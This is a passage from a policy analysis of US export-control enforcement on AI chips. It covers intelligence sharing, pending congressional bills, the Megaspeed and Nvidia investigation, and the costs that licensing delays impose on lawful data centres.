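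Chung would base the work in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which now does little more than keep agencies from interfering with each other's cases. The White House could also add chip smuggling to the classified list that sets priorities for intelligence collection. Otherwise, Chung expects the agencies to keep treating smuggling as a secondary task. Officials would also declassify some findings for companies and allies, such as patterns in the names of shell companies or the ports that smugglers favour.

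Chung does not estimate how many diversions this would prevent. Ten analysts would cost $4.9 million a year, based on the average cost of a post in the Commerce Department's request. They would meet the earlier benchmark of $50,000 per chip if they prevented the diversion of 97 chips a year, fewer than half the chips in one 27-server order. The $4.9 million does not include the value of the work the analysts would otherwise have done, which is harder to measure.

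More leads would also add to the backlog of BIS's agents. But a licensing officer can refuse an application based on a good lead without a criminal investigation, so the November 2026 licensing rule makes intelligence more useful than it was when Chung wrote.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) included that year's intelligence bill, which calls for a strategy on sharing intelligence about critical and emerging technologies, a "mission manager" for China, and the identification of entities that support the Chinese military. BIS could use those names when deciding whom to add to the Entity List.

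The next year's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would go further by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence for AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The assessment would cover the recipient country's export controls and its dealings with countries such as China and Russia, and would go to the President and the congressional intelligence committees.

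This could take a lot of work and do little to stop smugglers. The bill's definition of AI technology sets no minimum order size, and BIS now requires licences for many sales in Southeast Asia. The agencies could reuse one assessment of Malaysia for many licences, but that assessment would reveal little about a particular Malaysian reseller. A 90-day wait would cost an honest buyer of 27 servers about $930,000 in lost revenue, assuming each chip earned $2 an hour.

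The bill would also create a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, though counterintelligence usually means guarding against foreign spies, not finding smugglers. It would drop a required report on how the department and the intelligence agencies work together against foreign commercial threats, so Congress would have less information about whether cooperation was improving. A section on Indo-Pacific allies, whose priorities are mainly military, names Thailand and encourages cooperation with Taiwan but does not name Malaysia or Singapore.

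The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on 20 July.

#### Reports from cloud providers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) deals with Chinese customers who rent computing time instead of buying chips. U.S. law generally bars cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, so reporting a suspicious customer is legally risky. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

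Accounts of what the bill would do conflict. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that it would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, and Moolenaar, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, described it in similar terms. But the bill's official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government, which fits the voluntary version better.

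Voluntary reports could help BIS enforce its new limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies. An American provider might notice that several supposedly unrelated customers use the same payment account and run parts of the same training job, but it would lose revenue by reporting them. The bill would also do nothing to make an operator in Johor with no American business report its largest customer to BIS.

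The House has also passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips directly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that this could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

#### The August 2026 package

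On 7 August, Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced four bills. The most relevant is the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would make the Commerce and State departments report on China's AI capabilities within 180 days and then annually for three years. The departments would draw on existing intelligence and would have to estimate how many controlled chips smugglers and others had diverted to China, which routes and companies the chips had passed through, and what share of China's computing power they provided.

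A good official estimate of diversion would be valuable because the public estimates are so uncertain. But the public might not see it, because the bill requires the departments to publish only some findings, such as those on Chinese chip production. The diversion estimate is not among them and could go in a classified annex.

The *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) would let BIS hire up to 25 outside experts at a time, on terms of up to five years, for skills it has struggled to find through normal government hiring. These experts could include data scientists or people who know the Chinese server trade. Each expert's total pay could not exceed the Vice President's salary, which may be too little to attract a senior chip engineer.

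The *ADVERSARIES Act* (2026) would give BIS 90 days to review whether American subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List can buy goods that their parents cannot. A sale inside the United States is not usually an export, so these subsidiaries might be able to buy AI chips without a licence. The review would show how often this happens but would not stop it.

The fourth bill would set the same ten-year time limit for export cases as Mackenzie's House bill. All four have companion bills in the House, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the China report 47 to 0 in January.

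### How a secret lead becomes a case

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a broker in Shenzhen promises a customer 27 servers from a Malaysian reseller. A BIS analyst with the right clearance reads the report the next day, so the system has worked well up to this point.

The analyst cannot forward the report to the distributor that supplies the reseller, or even to an agent without a clearance. If the broker learned of the intercept, the NSA might lose access to every other conversation on that channel. The analyst has to ask the NSA for a version that leaves out the source, perhaps just the reseller's name and a warning that it may be diverting servers. If that took 90 days, and the reseller shipped an order every 18 days as EarthMade allegedly did, it would ship five orders containing 1,080 chips in that time.

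BIS could act sooner if its officials could use the classified version. They could refuse a licence, or start adding the reseller to the Entity List, without publishing the intercept. ECRA exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so BIS would rarely have to defend them in court.

A prosecution is much harder. Prosecutors would have to show the jury who wrote the message and what it means, and the defence could challenge how the government got it. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors use an unclassified summary if the defendant can mount substantially the same defence. If the judge refuses, the government may have to choose between revealing the secret and dropping charges.

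Agents therefore tend to treat an intercept as a guide to where other evidence might be. They can quickly get a warrant for the American distributor's emails, but the reseller's bank records are in Kuala Lumpur. The Justice Department has to request those from the Malaysian government, which may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under Malaysian law. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from other countries. If Malaysia took as long, the reseller could ship 16 more orders before the records arrived, unless BIS cut it off first.

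Investigators can get a reseller's emails more easily if it uses an American provider. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets US investigators demand data from providers under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. The technology trade group CCIA (2018) describes an exception for some foreign customers when disclosure would break the laws of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one that has a data agreement with the United States. The lawyer Jen Daskal reports that only Britain and Australia have agreements in force, and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. A provider in Malaysia could not use the exception, even if obeying an American warrant would break local privacy law, but it could ignore the warrant if it had no American presence.

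Intelligence is therefore likely to help stop shipments more often than it helps punish smugglers. It could also help agents make better use of other leads, including tips from paid insiders, by showing which ones match what the government already knows.

### What earlier joint efforts achieved

The closest precedent in the United States is the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in February 2023. It brought together prosecutors, BIS agents, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations in more than a dozen cities, with analysts in Washington to find leads. Prosecutors announced 14 cases in its first year.

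That number is a poor measure of what the strike force added, because some of the cases would probably have happened anyway. It also includes cases that weren't about smuggling. Two of the first five involved engineers accused of stealing source code from American companies. In February 2025 the Justice Department closed two related groups, a task force on Russian sanctions and a unit for corporate national security cases, but it did not announce an end to the strike force.

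Allied governments shared far more information about exports to Russia. Besides the evidence from captured weapons, they had commercial trade data, which BIS used to trace chips reaching Russia, according to a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan used such findings to draw up a common list of 50 high-priority goods, with customs codes that banks and shippers could look for. By September 2023, American banks had reported nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions that might have involved evasion of the Russia controls.

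The results were disappointing. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods it needed on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The allies knew about many of the routes but could not close them, partly because the goods moved through China and other countries that had not joined the controls.

In one respect, AI chips should be easier to track than the cheap parts used in Russia's weapons, which thousands of distributors sell. Nvidia makes most AI chips, and each has a serial number. But customs data would reveal less about AI chips, because an AI server can share a customs code with ordinary servers.

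### False matches, trade secrets and unwelcome warnings

A match between a buyer and an intelligence report can be wrong. In 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because so many shell companies were using them to supply Russia. Anyone at those addresses then faced a licence requirement, including honest companies that had hired the same firm to receive their mail. Different people's Chinese names can also look identical in English. An honest buyer may be unable to correct a mistake in a classified file that it does not know about.

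Companies also worry about their secrets. Nvidia's sales records would show intelligence agencies what its foreign customers are building, and those customers might prefer a supplier whose government knew less. Chung suggests separating the BIS staff who deal with companies from those who work with the agencies, and having inspectors general check that nobody misuses the data. But someone has to be allowed to see both kinds of data, because the most useful comparison may be between a serial number in Nvidia's files and a phrase in an intercepted message. One precedent for limited disclosure is a 2025 law that makes BIS give Congress details of certain licence applications and end-use checks but keeps everything except totals from the public, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act*.

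A warning can also put its recipient in a difficult position. During its campaign against Russian procurement, BIS sent some American companies lists of risky foreign buyers and told others that a particular customer might be diverting goods. A company that sells to such a customer after being warned will struggle to claim it was unaware of a "high probability" of diversion, the standard BIS used in the Cadence case. Some companies would therefore rather not be warned. Others will drop the customer immediately, because that is the safe choice for them even if the intelligence is weak. Doing so may alert a guilty customer that BIS is watching.

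Banking law offers a partial answer to this problem. It protects banks from being sued by customers over the suspicious transactions they report, and it forbids banks to tell those customers about the report. Congress could give chip sellers the same protection when they report a buyer or delay an order at BIS's request. The protection should not cover a seller that reads the warning and ships the servers anyway.

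## What does the Megaspeed case show about the limits of new powers?

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is 16 times the value of the servers in the EarthMade case. Nobody has proved in court that any of the chips went to China.

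Most of the proposals would give BIS more leads, money or legal powers. The Megaspeed case is a hard test of these proposals, because BIS already had a lead and the power to block the sales.

### What the government has confirmed

The main official account is a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Commerce opened its investigation after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

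The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a timeline updated on 1 December, also lists no public charges or court filings.

The Entity List rule covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will refuse them licences by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows US and local law, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

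### What is reported or disputed

The most serious allegation is that Nvidia got the Commerce investigation stopped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the New York Times report behind this allegation, which draws largely on unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

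These events could mean that Nvidia's approach led officials to shelve an awkward case, or that prosecutors took the case over to protect it from interference. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book". The departments issued their joint statement partly in response to what they called inaccurate reporting, but in it they did not mention the emails or the pause.

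Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the month also given in the joint statement. But Teter, testifying under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026, could not recall a block on sales in June. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), he said he had ordered one in October 2025, after an Nvidia team could not complete a check at a Malaysian site. The team had heard that Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place.

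The difference could involve a lot of hardware. If Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion worth of chips at a steady rate from June 2024 to October 2025, it bought about $1.2 billion worth in the last four months. Nvidia's shipping records should show whether Nvidia delivered any chips in those months.

It is also unclear where the chips are now. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Blackwell chips had reached a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang.

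### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). The committee's Republican summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), says only that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

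Huang was clearer at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing two days later. Asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips, he replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. He did not say Megaspeed was responsible. He said the leaks occur after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said their users were "not my customers", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

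In the House interview, Huang said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had done, or why it had stopped selling. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes, though members asked some questions repeatedly. The committee also says he routinely deletes his messages, so some evidence may be gone.

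Huang had a close personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and did not volunteer this to Nvidia's board. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which he says he does not believe. Even if he is right, he had a conflict of interest, because his own staff had to vet her as a customer.

Nvidia said after the Senate hearing that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The official's statement does not clear Megaspeed, the subject of the criminal investigation.

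### What senators want from Commerce

Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter (a notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence) that BIS has sent since 1 January 2025. The list would help test Nvidia's claim that it never received such a letter about Megaspeed.

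Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify and then changed his mind, and Scott threatened him with a subpoena, according to *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (Bragg, 2026). Scott called the reversal "troubling and potentially telling" and also summoned Kessler. At the 3 December hearing, Scott said Lutnick had again agreed to testify in public. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

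Nvidia also has to preserve records, including its communications with the Justice Department and any internal reviews of its export compliance, according to *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* (Williams and Cirrone, 2026).

### Would the proposals have made a difference?

Under existing law, BIS could have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter as soon as it had good reason to think that Megaspeed might divert chips. It would also have needed to send letters to the server builders that supplied Megaspeed. If Megaspeed bought at a steady rate over the year to June 2025, it spent about $400 million a month, so letters sent six months before the reported June block would have held up about $2.4 billion worth of chips.

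Officials may have held off on listing Megaspeed at first to keep the investigation secret. That reason became much weaker in June 2025, when agents interviewed the company's chief executive. Yet BIS waited another 17 months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, a period that included its long pause in additions to the list.

A notification rule could have helped earlier, because sellers would have reported Megaspeed's large orders as it placed them. BIS would not have had to wait until May 2025 to ask Nvidia for its records. The reports might also have shown which companies were connected. Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

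Whether location checks would have helped depends on what happened to the chips. If Bloomberg is right about the Chinese data centre, pings might have shown that chips had moved or stopped responding, giving investigators serial numbers to pursue. But if Megaspeed's Chinese customers used chips in Southeast Asia over the internet, every chip could have passed the checks. Scott raised both possibilities in his opening statement, which Hendrix (2026) printed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. BIS did not restrict data centres that serve large Chinese customers until its November 2026 rule, so Megaspeed may have been free to rent computing power to those customers before then.

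The Chip Security Act's reporting duty might have mattered even without pings. If Nvidia had relied on site visits to meet the Act's requirements, it would have had to tell BIS when its team could not confirm that the chips in Malaysia were still in place.

An end-user certificate would probably have done less. Megaspeed had real operations and could have described them truthfully, even if it planned to move some of the chips later. A licence requirement would have helped only if officials had checked Megaspeed's orders properly. Two senior Democrats allege in a letter about licensed H200 sales, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), that Commerce approved Chinese buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

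More agents might have shortened the first months of the investigation, but they too would have had to stop work when Commerce paused it. Shorter inspection deadlines would not have helped either.

A reward might have prompted someone who knew where the chips were to come forward. But the Nvidia staff who checked customers' sites generally could not have claimed one if those checks were compliance work. Any tip would also have gone to the Commerce Department, which already had an open case.

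Higher fines matter little unless someone brings a case, and investigators may not have the proof to support one. If Megaspeed illegally diverted a tenth of its $4.8 billion in purchases, the maximum civil fine would be $960 million under current law and $1.92 billion under the ECRA Penalty Increase Act.

More shared intelligence would have helped only if officials acted on it. Senior officials reportedly knew of the suspicions about Alice Huang, and Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Better cooperation with Singapore might have helped more than adding another analyst in Washington. Singapore says in September 2025 it asked the United States for help with its own investigation and received "limited information or assistance".

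### Did officials want to act?

The Commerce Department promotes American exports and also polices them through BIS, where Kessler oversees both licensing and enforcement. Teter testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, and that Kessler wanted one set of licence terms. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and passed their changes back to the government.

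Regulators often consult companies about rules, and Nvidia knows what its customers will accept. But these talks meant BIS needed Nvidia's cooperation on a deal that mattered to the president while the government was investigating one of Nvidia's customers.

The government also makes money from the sales it approves. Chips bound for China under the H200 policy pass through the United States, where they face a 25 percent tariff. The tariff on about $1.3 billion worth of H200s would bring in as much as all of BIS's penalties in 2025. The money goes to the Treasury, not BIS, but it still gives the administration a reason to keep the trade going.

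President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after it removed him over his conduct, even though the Justice Department's Megaspeed investigation was still open. He also said he would be willing to pardon Huang if necessary, though he did not expect to have to. Prosecutors could take such remarks as a signal, whether or not he meant them as one.

A bigger budget would not settle disagreements like the one over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting the company sooner, and Trump has said that Lutnick "might have delayed it", though there is no public proof that anyone ordered officials to be lenient with the company.

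### Could Congress make a case harder to shelve?

Congress could require BIS to report when it pauses or transfers a major case. Committee leaders can already demand export control information under ECRA, but they have to know what to ask for. Senator Elizabeth Warren used that power in July 2026 to ask about gaps in the chip rules, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). An automatic report within 30 days of the Megaspeed pause could have reached Congress about a year before the press revealed the pause.

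The main objection is that reports can leak, and a leak could warn suspects or smear innocent companies. Members of Congress might also press investigators to pursue a company for political reasons. A confidential notice could reduce these risks by giving only the company's name, the dates and the reason for the pause, but Congress would still have to act on it.

Limits on contact would address the August 2025 emails. The Justice Department has long had policies that restrict White House contact about particular cases. BIS could adopt a similar policy, under which a company's lawyers would deal with the assigned agents or prosecutors, and political appointees would record any approach they receive. But investigators need Nvidia's sales records and technical help, and a company's lawyers have legitimate reasons to talk to them. A ban on contact could make cooperation harder and push contact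 into private conversations. In this case the agents reportedly refused the meeting, so a contact log would mostly have helped establish whether Kessler gave permission.

Congress could review chip sales as it already reviews arms exports. An early House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given it 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries. Officials would have to defend a sale before the chips left. But the president can veto a resolution blocking a sale, as Trump did in 2019 with three resolutions on arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reviews would also delay lawful sales and give companies another group of officials to lobby. Congress would not have reviewed Megaspeed's purchases if they needed no licence.

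The most ambitious remedy would be to move enforcement from BIS to an independent office. It would have no sales to promote, and a director with a fixed term could resist pressure more easily. In 2010 the Obama administration wanted to consolidate export controls, with one agency for licensing and another to coordinate enforcement. Congress never created the licensing agency, and the coordination centre that resulted has little power.

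It would also be further from the licensing officers and engineers who decide whether a chip needed a licence. The president could probably still remove its director, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the sole head of the consumer finance regulator from being fired at will. Political leaders may also have good reasons to delay a case, such as protecting an intelligence source or a negotiation, and unlike an independent director, they answer to voters.

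Moving a case away from Commerce does not guarantee speed either. The Justice Department has led the Megaspeed investigation since 2025 and had announced no charges by early December 2026. That may reflect weak evidence, slow cooperation from abroad or a lack of will, and outsiders cannot yet tell which.

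## What would tighter enforcement cost lawful trade and allied data centres?

Much of the burden of enforcement falls on companies that follow the rules. A Malaysian cloud company that has never dealt with China now needs a US licence to buy AI chips, and its data centre may stand empty while BIS decides. Critics of stricter rules warn that this burden will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers.

| Cost | Who bears most of it | What is known about its size |
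|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, audits and customer checks | Exporters, chip factories, data centres | Official estimates cover little more than filling in forms |
| Waiting for a licence | Buyers | 62 days on average in 2025, for goods of all kinds |
| Idle buildings and power | Buyers and their lenders | Millions of dollars for a mid-sized site (example below) |
| Lost orders | Chipmakers and server builders | Small while other customers are waiting for the same chips |
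| Lost trust among foreign governments | American suppliers, over many years | Nobody has measured it |

### Paperwork

BIS estimates the paperwork each new rule will create, and its figures are very small. It expected the January 2025 rule for chip factories to produce 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions to take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. Some of these submissions include a questionnaire about the factory's customer, with questions about whether public records contradict the customer's account of its business, whether its website is hosted in another country, and how the factory resolved any doubts. Answering those questions properly about an unfamiliar company would take longer than 14 minutes.

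The paperwork estimate for the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China has a similar problem. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS predicted that the rule would add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of work a year. But the same notice says one application takes 29.7 minutes, which would make 49.5 hours for 100 applications. Neither total can include much of the work behind an application, since the exporter must also document how the buyer screens its own customers and hire an independent American laboratory to test the chips.

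BIS estimates that a broader set of licensing, shipping and enforcement forms imposes a yearly burden of 97,456 hours and a monetary cost of $0, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Annoying Licensing Forms*. The $0 figure presumably excludes wages.

The forms would be inexpensive even if these estimates were far off. If each of the 375 extra applications took 40 hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $1.5 million a year, about the price of five servers. The burden would be heavier for a small exporter with no compliance staff than for Nvidia, especially now that BIS, according to Powers (2026) in *Mind the Gap*, is engaging less with industry.

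Changing how a data centre operates could cost far more. The November 2026 rule counts computing power across linked sites, so Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. An operator with two separate pools can't move jobs to whichever has spare capacity. If that cut the time 8,000 chips were rented out from 80 to 75 percent, at $2 per chip per hour, the operator would lose about $7 million a year in revenue.

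### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, in 62 days on average, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The bureau notes that this was well below the 90-day legal benchmark, despite a 43-day government shutdown. But in fiscal 2023 it handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2 percent, according to Marine Link.

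Some BIS staff have blamed the delays on Kessler, who they say micromanages the bureau. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) cites staff turnover and the shutdown. Neither explanation accounts for most of the increase in the official average, which had already reached 60 days in 2024, before Kessler arrived.

Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The association compiled the figure from its members' data and has an interest in showing that licensing is slow.

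Some export licence applications have been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). Most of the companies surveyed said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. The council's members sell to China, where officials have more reason to hesitate, so their experience is a poor guide to licensing for sales to Malaysia.

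The official average processing time for licence applications counts only those BIS has finished with, so it can look reasonable even when difficult cases have not been acted on. One bill in the US Congress would make BIS also report the median time and the number of applications on hold without action, which would give buyers a much better idea of what to expect.

The steps in a review explain some of the variation. BIS can refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the application goes to one committee and then possibly another. The clock stops while BIS waits for an applicant to answer questions, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. A new data centre company with complicated ownership will probably get more questions than an established one.

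Britain decides most cases faster than the United States. It closed 66 percent of standard export licence applications within 20 working days in early 2026, and 92 percent within 60, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. But it made only 10,921 decisions in 2025, about a third of the American total, and they covered a different mix of goods.

None of these figures measures the wait for AI chips in Southeast Asia. Most buyers there needed no licence in practice until 19 November 2026, so no record has had time to build up.

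### What a 90-day delay would cost

Suppose a company in Johor has ordered 1,000 servers, containing 8,000 chips, at the EarthMade price of $281,000 per server. It has already paid for them with money borrowed at 10 percent a year, and has leased 10 megawatts of data centre space at $150 per kilowatt a month. It expects to rent out 80 percent of its chips at any time, for $2 an hour each, and to pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. All of these figures except the server price are illustrative assumptions.

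| Item | Calculation | Amount over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the servers | $281 million × 10% × 90 ÷ 365 | $6.9 million |
| Empty space | 10,000 kW × $150 × 3 months | $4.5 million |
| Lost rental income | 8,000 × $2 × 2,160 hours × 80% | $27.6 million |
| Electricity saved | 10,000 kW × 2,160 hours × $0.10 | −$2.2 million |

Adding up the whole table would overstate the loss, because the company would have used the rental income to pay the interest and the lease. If the chips enter and leave service 90 days late, the delay costs the company $11.4 million in interest and lease payments on empty space, or about 4 percent of what it paid for the servers. It would lose more if chip rental prices fell in the meantime.

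If the chips will be obsolete on a fixed date, the company permanently loses 90 days of rental income, minus the cost of electricity. That loss is about $25 million, which is 9 percent of the price, or roughly $3,200 a chip. The company would lose more if a customer got tired of waiting and signed with a competitor.

The loss could also be close to zero. If the servers take six months to arrive and the company applies for a licence when it orders them, a 90-day review causes no delay. An unexpected delay costs far more than a predictable one of the same length, because a company that knows about the wait can schedule its building lease and loan around it.

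At $25 million per 90 days, each day of delay costs this company about $280,000. Another licensing officer would cost BIS $486,000 a year, based on the average cost of a post in the Commerce Department's request, which is less than the company would save if this one review were two days shorter. But American taxpayers would be paying to save a Malaysian company money, which may be why Congress finds it easier to fund agents than licensing officers.

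The example also allows a rough comparison of licensing's cost and benefit. If reviews each year delayed 100,000 honestly purchased chips by 90 days, at a cost of $3,200 a chip, buyers would lose $320 million a year. To stay within the earlier benchmark of $50,000 per diversion prevented, licensing would have to stop about 6,400 diversions a year. That is 4.6 percent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of smuggling in 2024, but 64 percent of their low estimate.

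### The AI Diffusion Rule

According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with some exceptions. Companies in 18 close allies could have bought with few limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained cut off. Every other country would have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies.

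The ranking divided the European Union, putting ten members in the top group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. The European Commission objected the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft complained that the quotas would make customers in countries such as Switzerland and Israel doubt that they could get enough American computing power.

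Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That can't be right for the whole market, because customers billed in the United States accounted for 47 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its financial year to January 2025, and the rule put no limit on sales to them. Glueck also made the prediction before BIS published the final text.

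The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the AI diffusion rule, far fewer than the volume of protest might suggest. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the thinking behind the rule to survive the change of president. But the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

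The replacement took 18 months. The old rule stayed in the regulations during that time, and Morrison Foerster say it was unclear which parts still reflected BIS's policy. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including a control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, so every estimate of its cost remained a forecast, and this history doesn't prove that strict chip rules are unaffordable, as opponents sometimes claim. Many of the objections were to the quotas and the ranking of allies. The enforcement proposals now before Congress include neither, and inspections and location checks don't limit how many chips a country like Poland can buy.

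The episode shows that allied governments will fight a rule that treats them as second-class partners, and that a rule can create uncertainty even if nobody enforces it. The Gibson Dunn lawyers were also partly right, because all five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 had been in the middle group and now face licensing again, though without quotas.

### Who objects to the November 2026 rule?

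Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so most formal objections may not have been filed yet. BIS has handled earlier rules the same way. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comment on the chip factory rule (*SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR*, 2025) in March 2025, after the rule had taken effect.

BIS will also have to run the licensing under a rule that other parts of the government wrote, which adds to the uncertainty. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

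Singapore's government is discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips. Malaysia's government says that since July 2025 it has required its own permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country (EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026)). An honest company moving servers from Malaysia to Thailand may therefore need permission from two governments.

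Many companies in the region serve both American and Chinese customers. Greg Poling of CSIS told the broadcaster CNA that serving both would get "progressively harder" until companies had to choose between them. EconoTimes points out that the rule sets tests for particular shipments and uses and does not require companies to leave the Chinese market. Under that part of the rule, a data centre can still serve Chinese customers below the computing limit without a licence. But a cautious operator might drop all its Chinese customers to avoid having to prove that it was within the limit.

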